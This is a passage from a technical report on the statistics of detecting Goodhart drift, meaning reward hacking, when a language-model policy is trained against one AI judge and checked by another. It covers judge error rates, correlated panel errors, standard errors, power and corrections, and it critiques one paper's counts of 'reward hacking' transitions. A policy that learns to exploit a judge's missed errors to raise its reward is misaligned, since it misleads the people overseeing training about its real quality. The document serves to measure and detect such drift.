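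The held-out person had an alpha of 0.807 and the judge 0.786. The judge's rank correlation was slightly higher, at 0.831 against 0.822. These figures overstate agreement for both, because they pool three kinds of conversation that differ in average harm, which makes $D_e$ larger. For advice on risky actions alone, the judge's alpha was 0.640 against the person's 0.796, although the judge's rank correlation was still higher. The responses came from policies during training, so they don't give a baseline for an untrained policy, but none of the policies had trained on this judge's scores.

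The judge rated responses as less harmful than people did. On a scale from 1 to 5, its average was 2.5 for advice responses, compared with 3.3 from people, and 1.7 for responses in therapy conversations, compared with 2.1. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that a constant offset cancels in their main measure, the difference in harm between two groups of users. But the offset was twice as large for the advice responses, which were the more harmful set. Measured from the bottom of the scale, the judge's average was about 65% of the human average in both cases (1.5 out of 2.3, and 0.7 out of 1.1). A judge that compresses the scale in this way would miss about a third of any increase in harm. Two pairs of averages are too few to tell compression from an offset that varies by topic, and on political questions the judge and the people gave nearly the same average.

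How much two judges disagree also depends on what they grade. Eshuijs and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescore 3,300 responses. For harmfulness, 82% of its scores were within one point of the original judge's on a ten-point scale. For how well the response did its intended task, only 16% were, but the rank correlation was 0.72, so the two judges put the responses in a broadly similar order while using different parts of the scale. Agreement was worst for the training reward, where the rank correlation was 0.57. For that score, the judge had to guess how satisfied a user would be from a one-sentence description of what the user wanted.

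### Gaps before training begins

The best baseline for rubric rewards comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who compared candidate training judges before choosing among them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they were about to train, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. Each candidate judge marked every criterion as met or unmet, and they compared its verdicts with the majority vote of their reference panel. The first three columns of numbers are percentages of all medical criteria. The starting gap, in percentage points, is the share of criteria the candidate passed (second column) minus the share the panel passed (third column).

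| Candidate judge | Agrees with panel | Passes, panel fails | Fails, panel passes | Starting gap, medical | Starting gap, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 5.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 | +3.5 | +15.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 1.0 | +36.1 | +29.5 |

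A team using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge would start with a gap of about 15 points in science and under 4 in medicine, before any updates. The gap in reward would differ somewhat, because the actual rewards also weight the criteria. GPT-4o-mini disagrees with the panel on 17% of medical criteria, and the medical gap is small partly because most of those disagreements happen to cancel. That gap could widen considerably if the policy learned to produce more responses that the judge wrongly passes without also producing more that it wrongly fails.

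The two weakest judges err mostly by accepting too much. Gupta and Joshi find the same tendency among model-based judges. For example, one judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and failed 16.2% of right ones. But they also cite a reward model that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and failed 39.2% of right ones, so it isn't safe to assume that a given judge is too lenient.

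The voting rule also affects the baseline. Mahmoud and colleagues used the panel's majority vote to compare candidates, but based the reference reward during training on its unanimous verdicts. If a team switched rules between its baseline and its training run, the gap could change for that reason alone.

They also checked the judges against medical and science experts, who had labelled about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They scored each judge by macro-F1, which combines precision (the share of its verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds) and averages the result over passes and fails. In medicine, the three panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. These scores give little reason to presume that the panel is right when it disagrees with GPT-OSS-120B. However, the experts graded answers by older GPT-4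 models, so the results might differ on Qwen's answers.

Combining the panel's verdicts didn't help much either. Its unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine, slightly below its best single member.

### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel improves on its members by averaging out their errors, but this works poorly if they make the same errors. Suppose $n$ judges each have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

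$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right].$$

With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the first expression equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ gives the number of independent judges that would do as well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items, each of which 100 people had also labelled. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when its label differed from the human majority's. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. If the average correlation stays the same, adding judges can't raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

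All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. The whole panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single judge was right on 71.8%.

Some items are harder than others, which would make errors coincide even if the judges had nothing else in common. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. Many of the shared errors also went in the same direction, with "contradiction" wrongly chosen in about half of the confusions on the 51 items, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of all items. The judges may have a lower threshold for contradiction than people do, in which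 case some of what is counted as error is a difference in standards.

Other panels show the same problem to different degrees.

| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 (implied) | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labels for online shopping, were configurations of a smaller number of models. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even with few effective votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges whose training differed only in the seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 across different models. In the same paper, a test that counted every vote as independent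 evidence found a significant result in 79% of repeated samples of 100 response pairs, while a test that counted each pair once found one in 52%.

If the errors of the three judges on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel were as strongly correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the panel would be equivalent to about 1.7 judges with independent errors. Each member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but that isn't evidence that their errors were independent. Two equally accurate judges with independent errors would each have to be right about 97% of the time to agree on 95% of verdicts. The comparison with experts gives no sign that the panel's judges were that accurate, though experts also disagree with each other.

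Whether the panel shares errors with the training judge matters most for the gap between training reward and evaluation scores, because adding judges of the same kind won't reveal an error they all make.

### A baseline that goes out of date

A baseline measured on the untrained policy shows how the judges treat that policy's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the policy makes. In Gupta and Joshi's earlier example, the checker's *true negative rate* (the share of wrong answers it rejected) fell from 0.68 to 0.17 when it graded a stronger model.

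In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and also check solutions without seeing the known answers. The checkers graded eight responses per model on each problem, half of them correct where possible. Each checker graded responses from every model, so any change in its error rates came from what it was grading. As the models producing the answers got stronger, the checkers rejected far fewer of the wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of the right ones. On harder problems, the checkers rejected more correct answers, but difficulty had no clear effect on how many wrong ones they caught.

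The effect on the gap between training and evaluation scores can be large. Suppose a training judge passes 90% of correct answers throughout, but its true negative rate falls from 0.68 to 0.17 while the policy goes from 40% to 60% correct. The judge's pass rate rises from 55% to 87%. A perfect evaluation judge would record a rise of only 20 points, so the gap widens by 12. A team relying on the error rates in its original baseline would have expected the gap to shrink, because the training judge would have fewer wrong answers to pass.

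Whether those 12 points are Goodhart drift depends on why the wrong answers became harder to catch. A more capable model may make subtler mistakes, whatever reward it trained on. Or training on this judge may have reinforced the mistakes it misses. Zhou and colleagues compared separate models, which can't show how much each explanation contributes during a training run. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where a model that scores reasoning steps lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. But they add that nobody has directly measured, during training, how far checks on a fixed set of responses understate the errors a policy can exploit.

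Testing a judge on artificial mistakes or another model's mistakes has a similar weakness. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats a judge's chance of wrongly accepting an answer as varying from one mistake to another. A judge may catch nearly all random mistakes and still miss most of those that a particular model tends to make. The test set should therefore consist of errors made by the model being judged.

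### Refreshing the baseline

The easiest control is to regrade the starting responses whenever the team grades a new checkpoint. If the gap on these unchanged responses moves by more than the noise measured at the start, the judging has changed, perhaps because a company has updated its model.

A team can also get better responses without further training by having a stronger model answer the same prompts or giving the untrained policy more detailed instructions. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric itself into the instructions, the untrained policy's reference reward in medicine was 0.75 out of 1, higher than training ever achieved without the rubric. Having both judges grade such answers shows how they differ on high-scoring responses that weren't optimized against any judge. However, answers written to a rubric may follow its wording closely, which probably makes them easier to grade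 than a trained policy's answers.

A more informative control is a second run that starts from the same model and uses the same prompts but trains on a different reward, with both original judges grading its checkpoints. Suppose the training judge's score rises by 15 points and the evaluation judge's falls by 2 in the main run, as in the earlier example, while in the control run they rise by 9 and 3. The gap widens by 17 points in the main run and by 6 in the control, so ordinary changes in the policy don't readily explain the remaining 11 points.

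Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs would suit this design because they differ only in the training judge. One run used GPT-4o-mini and the other used GPT-OSS-120B. Grading the second run's checkpoints with GPT-4o-mini would show how far its scores diverge from the panel's on a policy that never trained against it.

The comparison is only fair if the control policy changes about as much as the main one. If the control barely improves, it will show too little ordinary widening, and the main run will look worse than it is. A team might therefore compare checkpoints of similar quality rather than checkpoints at the same step. Matching on length as well is riskier, because if the main policy is exploiting a preference for long answers, choosing equally long answers from the control removes part of the effect the team is looking for.

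Using the evaluation judge as the control policy's reward would spoil that judge as an independent check. If a third judge shares the training judge's weaknesses, the control policy would learn to exploit some of them too, and subtracting the control's widening would hide part of the drift. An answer key, where one exists, avoids most of this. Otherwise the third judge should at least come from a different model family, although even across families the errors in *SynthAVE* had a correlation of 0.34.

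## Error from prompts, sampled responses and repeated judging

In the control comparison above, the gap widened by 17 points in the main run and by 6 in the control. Both figures depend on which prompts the team drew, which responses the policy sampled and random variation in how the judges graded them. A standard error measures this uncertainty, and splitting it into its sources shows whether collecting more prompts, responses or grades would reduce it.

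### Three layers of chance

Suppose a team uses $n$ prompts, samples $k$ responses to each and has both judges grade every response $c$ times. Each pair of grades gives one gap, which is a sum of four parts:

$$g = \mu + p + r + e$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gap over all the prompts the team could have drawn. The term $p$ is how far this prompt's average gap lies from $\mu$, $r$ is how far this response's gap lies from the prompt's average, and $e$ is judge noise on this pair of calls.

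The average of $N$ independent values has $1/N$ of the variance of a single value. The team's average gap contains $n$ values of $p$, $nk$ values of $r$ and $nkc$ values of $e$, so its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nkc}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one part. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the first two terms for benchmark questions and a model's answers to them. The third term comes from having a judge that can change its verdict.

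The same formula works for a widening, except that $\sigma_p^2$ is now the variance between prompts in how much their true gap widened, and the other two variances each include noise from both checkpoints.

In this hypothetical example, a team uses 300 prompts and scores between 0 and 1, with one response per prompt at each checkpoint and one call per judge. The widening on single prompts has a standard deviation of 0.25, or a variance of 0.0625. Of that variance, 0.0225 comes from prompts, 0.03 from responses and 0.01 from judge noise. The table gives the standard error, in points out of 100, when the team increases the number of prompts, responses per prompt or calls per judge and keeps the other two fixed.

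| What the team increases | As planned | Twice as many | Ten times as many | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge calls per response | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.32 |
| Responses per prompt | 1.44 | 1.19 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Prompts | 1.44 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0 |

More prompts reduce all three terms, because $n$ is in every denominator. More responses per prompt reduce the response and judge terms. More judge calls per response reduce only the judge term, which is the smallest here, so even unlimited calls would lower the standard error by less than a tenth.

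Grading a second response to the same prompt takes as many judge calls as regrading the first, and it averages out response noise as well as judge noise. Sampling a second response is therefore better unless generation takes a lot of compute. New prompts are better still, but someone may have to write a rubric for each.

### How large the layers are

These variances are invented, and real ones differ between tasks. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), researchers collected each system's answers three times and had a panel of three judges grade each set three times. The standard deviation between sets was 1.6 to 3.1 times the standard deviation between gradings of the same set. The researchers concluded that collecting new answers was a better use of the budget than regrading old ones.

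Judge noise can be small in an average score even when individual verdicts are unstable. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini judged 200 instances per task ten times each, and the 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow compared with the spread across all the models, but similar in size to the differences between models ranked next to each other.

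*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a much noisier case, in which 44.7% of the variance in single scores came from differences between repeated judge calls on the same question. Even so, unlimited judge calls would reduce the standard error of an average score by about 26%, while doubling the number of questions would reduce it by 29%. Unlimited calls reduce the error more than doubling the prompts only if judge noise makes up more than half of the variance. That could happen when a team measures how much the gap between two judges' scores widens from one checkpoint to another, because stable differences between prompts largely cancel but judge noise doesn't. A team can check by having both judges grade 100 responses twice, which gives two measurements of the gap for each response. Half the average squared difference between the two measurements estimates the judge variance in the gap at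 one checkpoint.

Repeating calls also doesn't measure the effect of the wording of the judge's instructions, since every call uses the same wording. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing how randomly one judge model sampled its output moved its agreement with the reference labels by at most 0.6 points, while minor wording changes could move it by 1 to 5 points. If a team keeps the wording fixed, any constant effect it has becomes part of the offset. If the team edits the instructions between checkpoints, the edit alone could widen the gap by several points.

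When checkpoints come from closely related runs, most of the error in comparing them may come from sampling responses. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software-repair tasks. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from sampling responses, so the tasks contributed only about 3% of the variance. Sampling many responses per task would therefore have reduced the error nearly as well as adding many more tasks. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the proportions may not hold for rubric scores.

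### One widening per prompt

The team gets most out of its prompts by using the same ones at both checkpoints and having both judges grade the same responses. For each prompt it then calculates one number:

$$D_i = (T_{i,2} - E_{i,2}) - (T_{i,1} - E_{i,1})$$

where $T_{i,1}$ is the training judge's average score for prompt $i$ at the first checkpoint, and so on. Here are four invented prompts, with gaps in points.

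| Prompt | Gap at step 100 | Gap at step 400 | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +30 | +37 | +7 |
| B | −10 | −6 | +4 |
| C | +5 | +14 | +9 |
| D | +15 | +19 | +4 |
| Average | +10 | +16 | +6 |

The gap differs greatly between prompts, but it widens by a similar amount on each. If we treat the two columns of gaps as unrelated samples, the standard error of the 6-point widening is about 12 points. If we calculate it from the four prompts' individual widenings, it is about 1.2 points.

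Real data rarely pair this well. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.25 at each checkpoint and a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints, the widenings also have a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error with 300 prompts is then 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 if the team ignores the pairing.

To test for a widening, the team divides the average of the $D_i$ by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the $D_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. A result beyond ±1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The team can also use the *bootstrap*, in which a program draws 300 prompts from the original 300 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the average widening. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages gives a 95% interval for the widening. Each draw of a prompt should include all its scores, from both checkpoints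 and both judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also recommends preserving the pairing when resampling.

A common mistake is to treat every response as a separate observation. Responses to the same prompt share that prompt's peculiarities, so treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. With four responses per prompt and the variances used above, the standard error is 1.04 points, but treating all 1,200 responses as independent gives 0.72. Averaging within each prompt first avoids the problem, and the team can then get a valid interval without estimating the three variances.

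### What 300 prompts can detect

With 300 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is $0.25/\sqrt{300} = 0.0144$, or 1.44 points. The 95% interval is the observed widening plus or minus about 2.8 points (1.96 × 1.44).

This doesn't mean that the team will reliably notice a true widening of 2.8 points. Its estimate would fall below 2.8 about half the time, and it would then miss the change. *Power* is the probability of detecting a change of a given size. For 80% power, the true widening has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

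$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times 1.44 \approx 4.0 \text{ points.}$$

Halving the smallest detectable widening takes four times as many prompts, so the team would need about 1,200 to detect 2 points. (Miller gives a similar example that calls for 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points. Its variance of 1/9 should be 1/12 for the correlation it assumes, which brings the number down to about 730.)

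An insignificant result by itself is therefore weak evidence about whether the gap widened. If the observed widening is 2 points, the interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8, so the gap may have widened by nearly 5 points or not at all.

The same method works for the evaluation judge's score alone. In the earlier example with 200 prompts, the gap widened by 17 points while the evaluation score fell by 2. If both changes have a per-prompt standard deviation of 0.25, each has a standard error of 1.8 points. The interval for the widening is 13.5 to 20.5 points, and the interval for the change in the evaluation score is −5.5 to +1.5 points. The team can be confident that the judges moved apart, but not that the evaluation score fell.

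Formulas based on the normal distribution become unreliable with few prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with right-or-wrong answers and a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual normal-based 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also gave intervals that were too narrow. For a single pass rate, they recommend the Wilson interval, which is more reliable in small samples, or a simple Bayesian calculation.

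Averages of many rubric criteria vary more smoothly than right-or-wrong answers, so 300 prompts should usually be enough to detect a widening gap. The danger is missing an exploit that affects few prompts. Suppose the policy learns an exploit that widens the gap by 100 points on 2% of prompts and changes nothing elsewhere. The true average widening is 2 points, but a sample of 50 prompts has a 36% chance of missing every affected prompt. If that happens and the gaps on the other prompts don't vary at all, the estimated widening and its standard error are both zero. A bootstrap can't help because it only redraws prompts already in the sample.

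### Prompts that come in groups

The calculations so far assume that the prompts are independent, but often they aren't. Several may concern the same patient or passage of text, or be variants of one problem. If the policy learns something that widens the gap on one of them, it will probably widen the gap on the others too.

When prompts come in groups of $g$ and their widenings have correlation $\rho$ within a group, the variance of the average is multiplied by the *design effect*, $1 + (g-1)\rho$, the same factor as for judges with correlated errors. If the 300 prompts come in 60 groups of five and $\rho$ is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2.2}$, from 1.4 points to about 2.1, and the 95% interval becomes plus or minus 4.2 points. The smallest widening the team can detect with 80% power rises from 4 points to 6, the same as with 136 independent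 prompts.

Real benchmarks show both larger and smaller effects. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for groups. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the grouped standard error was three times as large. On RACE-H, which has far fewer questions per passage, it was only 10% larger. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. These ratios reflect correlations between scores. A passage that is equally hard at both checkpoints adds nothing to a widening, so a team needs to estimate $\rho$ from the widenings themselves.

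To allow for groups, the team can average the widenings within each group and treat the 60 group averages as its data, or bootstrap whole groups. Both methods need a fair number of groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. The average score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when Qiu drew ten versions from each of ten templates. In the second case, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time, and an interval from bootstrapping whole templates contained it 85% of the time.

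Ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ. Qiu therefore estimates the correlation from other data and uses it to widen the ordinary interval, which brought coverage for average accuracy back to between 93% and 98%. A team with few groups could estimate $\rho$ from earlier runs on a larger set of prompts. It shouldn't assume a value, because the correlation was 0.74 between versions of a GSM-Symbolic template and only about 0.04 between software tasks from the same code repository.

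### Other prompts, but the same two checkpoints

An interval over prompts estimates how much the result would vary if the team drew new prompts of the same kind, sampled new responses from the same two checkpoints and had the same judges grade them. It leaves out variation from anything that was the same for all the prompts.

The choice of checkpoint is another source of error. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) followed models with a billion parameters through pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a set of science questions varied by up to 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. Some benchmarks had little sampling error but still fluctuated a lot between checkpoints, so a narrow interval at one checkpoint doesn't guarantee a similar score at the next.

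If the gap at each checkpoint fluctuates in this way with a standard deviation of 1 point, the two checkpoints together add a variance of 2 to the 2.08 (1.44 squared) from prompts, responses and judging. The standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.0 points. Adding prompts cannot bring it below 1.4, but averaging neighbouring checkpoints can. In Wang's comparison of two training runs, averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5, mostly by reducing noise in the sampled answers. However, averaging over five checkpoints blurs any change within them.

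Another judge could also give a different result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) breaks down the variance in safety ratings of four models' answers to 36 prompts. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and a further 16.7% came from judges differing more on some items than on others. Unlike a constant offset, these item-dependent differences may not cancel when a team measures how much the gap between reward and evaluation scores has widened, because training changes the items. A team with one evaluation judge can't estimate how much they matter, but the baseline disagreement measured before training gives a rough idea.

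The interval also does not cover variation from retraining with another seed. It can show that this policy's gap widened on prompts of this kind, but the same training recipe might not widen the gap again.

### Correcting for known error rates

An interval also says nothing about systematic error, but a team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them, at least when the verdicts are yes or no. Rearranging the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate, $P = f + Jq$ with $J = 1 - f - m$, gives an estimate of the share truly met:

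$$\hat{q} = \frac{P - f}{J}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a judge passes 32% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, so $J = 0.58$. If it passes 55.2% of a policy's answers, the corrected estimate of the share that are right is (0.552 − 0.32)/0.58, or 40%.

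The error rates are estimates too, usually from answers that people have labelled. With $N$ answers to grade, $N_0$ labelled wrong answers and $N_1$ labelled right ones, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{P(1-P)}{N} + (1-\hat{q})^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{N_0} + \hat{q}^2\,\frac{m(1-m)}{N_1}\right].$$

With 100 labelled answers of each kind, the standard error in the example is at least 5 points no matter how many answers the judge grades. When Lee and colleagues corrected win rates on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, their 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the judges they tested there was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than an estimate from the human labels alone.

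If a judge's error rates stay fixed between checkpoints, $f$ cancels and the corrected change in its score is $\Delta P / J$. In the earlier example, the scores of the judges with $J = 0.9$ and $J = 0.5$ rose by 27 and 15 points as true quality rose by 30. Dividing gives 27/0.9 = 30 and 15/0.5 = 30, so the 12-point widening of the gap between their scores disappears. If a widening too large for chance remains after both judges are corrected, at least one judge's error rates must have changed, although the calculation doesn't identify which judge. This check is fairly coarse. With 100 labelled answers of each kind per judge, uncertainty about the two values of $J$ alone gives the corrected widening an interval of about plus or minus 7 points.

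### When the error rates are old

The correction assumes that the judge grades a right or wrong answer the same way whether it comes from the labelled set or from the policy being graded. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if the share of right answers changes. This is an advantage over several other correction methods, since training is supposed to change that share. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can fail if length or style affects the judge differently in the two sets.

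Training can change both. In the earlier example of a baseline going out of date, the judge's false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%, and it ended up passing 87% of answers when only 60% were correct. Correcting the later score with the old error rates gives (0.872 − 0.32)/0.58, or 95%. The uncorrected score overstates the policy's accuracy by 27 points, and the "corrected" one by 35. In general, if the error rates have changed by $\Delta f$ and $\Delta m$ since the team measured them, the corrected score is off by

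$$\frac{(1-q)\,\Delta f - q\,\Delta m}{J},$$

and a judge with a low $J$ magnifies the mistake. Applied to the training judge, an outdated correction hides drift by making the judge's new errors look like real progress.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls it "transport failure" when the prompts stay the same but a new policy's responses change the relation between judge scores and truth. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with judges that couldn't see the correct answers. During training, the judges accepted more of the policy's answers while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell. By the formula for $P$, this can't happen with a positive $J$ and fixed error rates, so the judges' error rates must have changed.

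The gap between a judge's reward and true accuracy doesn't always change much during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward, and checked 25,600 of the policy's own answers per run against an answer key. The gap stayed flat over training, and the average reward never exceeded the accuracy. However, in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all eight were right or all were wrong, so those groups provided almost no training signal. The policy may have had little opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses.

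To find out, the team can label a fresh sample of responses at the later checkpoint. *Causal Judge Evaluation* does this for each new policy and tests whether the true labels differ on average from the values that the old calibration predicts. If they do, the team has to measure the judge's error rates again or stop using the judge's scores to estimate the policy's quality. A small sample is enough when the change is large. With 100 wrong answers from the later checkpoint, the team would measure a false positive rate of 83% with a standard error of about 4 points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from the old 32%.

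## What noise alone does to counts of "reward up, judge down"

Random rises and falls in scores largely cancel when a team averages over many prompts, but not when it counts the prompts on which the training reward rose and the evaluation score fell. Each such prompt adds one to the count whether exploitation or luck moved the scores, so the count will usually be above zero even if the policy hasn't changed.

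*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) bases a diagnostic on a count of this kind. The policies were small, about the size of GPT-2, and the training judge was a learned reward model. Most runs used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, with different penalties for moving away from the starting model. "Aggressive PPO" had no penalty. Two evaluation judges, by default Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, each rated every response once for helpfulness from 1 to 10.

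Abahana compared the scores for the same 64 prompts at neighbouring checkpoints, which gave 1,920 transitions across all the runs. A transition counted as reward hacking if the training reward rose and Claude's score fell, each by more than $10^{-8}$ (in practice, by any amount). GPT-4o-mini's score didn't affect this label.

| Training reward | Claude's score | Abahana's label | Aggressive PPO | All settings |
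|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 | 100 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 | 127 |
| Down | Down | Optimization collapse | 27 | 99 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 | 122 |
| One or both unchanged | | Stagnation or mixed | 136 | 1,472 |

The paper's main figure is the 37 cases out of 256 for aggressive PPO, or 14.45%, with a 95% interval from 10.16% to 18.75%.

### A quarter by chance

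Suppose two checkpoints' scores differ only because of luck in the sampled responses and the grading. The checkpoints are then interchangeable, so each score is as likely to rise as to fall. If the luck in the two scores is also independent, the training reward rises and Claude's score falls in a quarter (½ × ½) of the cases where both scores move.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in counts of questions that a model gets right before training and wrong afterwards. Two classifiers that guess at random between two answers would show 25% "forgetting". The paper therefore subtracts the losses that guessing would produce. By its formula, if accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, lucky guesses account for about 2 percentage points of the apparent forgetting.

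Abahana publishes the counts but doesn't compare them with a chance rate, so the comparisons below are this report's own calculations. Both scores moved in 120 of the aggressive PPO transitions. Of these, 30 would be expected to count as reward hacking by chance, and Abahana found 37. The chance rate is 30/256, or 11.7%, which is well inside the published interval. Noise alone would give a rate above zero, so the fact that the interval excludes zero isn't evidence of hacking.

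A simple test is whether the two scores moved in opposite directions more often than in the same direction. For aggressive PPO, they moved in opposite directions 67 times and in the same direction 53 times. The chi-square statistic is (67 − 53)²/120, or about 1.6, and chance would give a split at least this uneven about 20% of the time. Over all settings, the split is 249 to 199, with a chi-square of about 5.6 (p ≈ 0.02). That p-value assumes 448 independent cases, which is doubtful because the same 64 prompts recur throughout and neighbouring transitions share a checkpoint.

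Even if the excess of opposite movements is real, it doesn't point to Goodhart drift. In 127 cases the reward rose while Claude's score fell, and in 122 cases the reverse happened. If the checkpoints were interchangeable, these two counts should be about equal, even if the scores were not independent. Drift should make the first count larger than the second. Inter-judge disagreement, in which the reward model tends to prefer the responses Claude dislikes, would raise both counts equally.

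Among the cases where both scores moved, the training reward rose 227 times and fell 221 times, so there is little sign of the rise that drift requires. In a more successful run, the chance rate would be higher than a quarter. If the training reward rose on 90% of prompts and the evaluation score moved up or down at random, 45% of prompts would count as reward hacking. It would then be more useful to compare how often the evaluation score fell and how often it rose on the prompts where the reward rose.

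### More movement, more "hacking"

Abahana finds that the rate of reward hacking depends on the training method, and takes this as a sign that failures concentrate in particular kinds of optimization. The rate is also higher in settings where both scores changed more often. The figures below are percentages of all transitions in each setting. UP-PPO is a version of aggressive PPO that subtracts a penalty from the reward when the reward model is uncertain.

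| Setting | Both scores moved | Reward up, Claude down | Reward down, Claude up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive PPO | 46.9 | 14.5 | 11.7 |
| UP-PPO, smaller penalty | 41.0 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| UP-PPO, larger penalty | 39.8 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| PPO, drift penalty 0.03 | 27.3 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| PPO, drift penalty 0.001 | 26.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| PPO, drift penalty 0.01 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| PPO, drift penalty 0.005 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
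| Reference models | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A method that changes more of the policy's responses gives both scores more chances to move, and about a quarter of those movements will look like hacking. This effect could account for about half the difference between aggressive PPO and UP-PPO. Abahana treats the difference as only suggestive because its confidence interval includes zero.

The reference models, which were trained on example answers or directly on preference pairs, are useful as an accidental control. Abahana graded them at several points too, and the published labels imply that the average training reward was exactly the same at both ends of at least four of their eight transitions. That is hard to explain unless the responses were identical. If they were identical in all eight, Claude gave a different score to the same text in 94 of 512 cases, or 18%. The reference models' hacking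 rate of zero would then be uninformative, because a case counts as hacking only if the training reward rises, and theirs never changed.

Similarly, the two evaluation judges' average scores moved in opposite directions in 14 of the 31 checkpoint transitions, close to the 15 or 16 expected if each average moved at random. For the reference models, the count was 4 of 8. Abahana calls such cases "evaluator gaming", but notes that small shifts in the averages could be causing them. When Abahana ignored changes of up to 0.1 points, only 1 of the 31 transitions still counted as evaluator gaming, and no checkpoint average met the definition of reward hacking.

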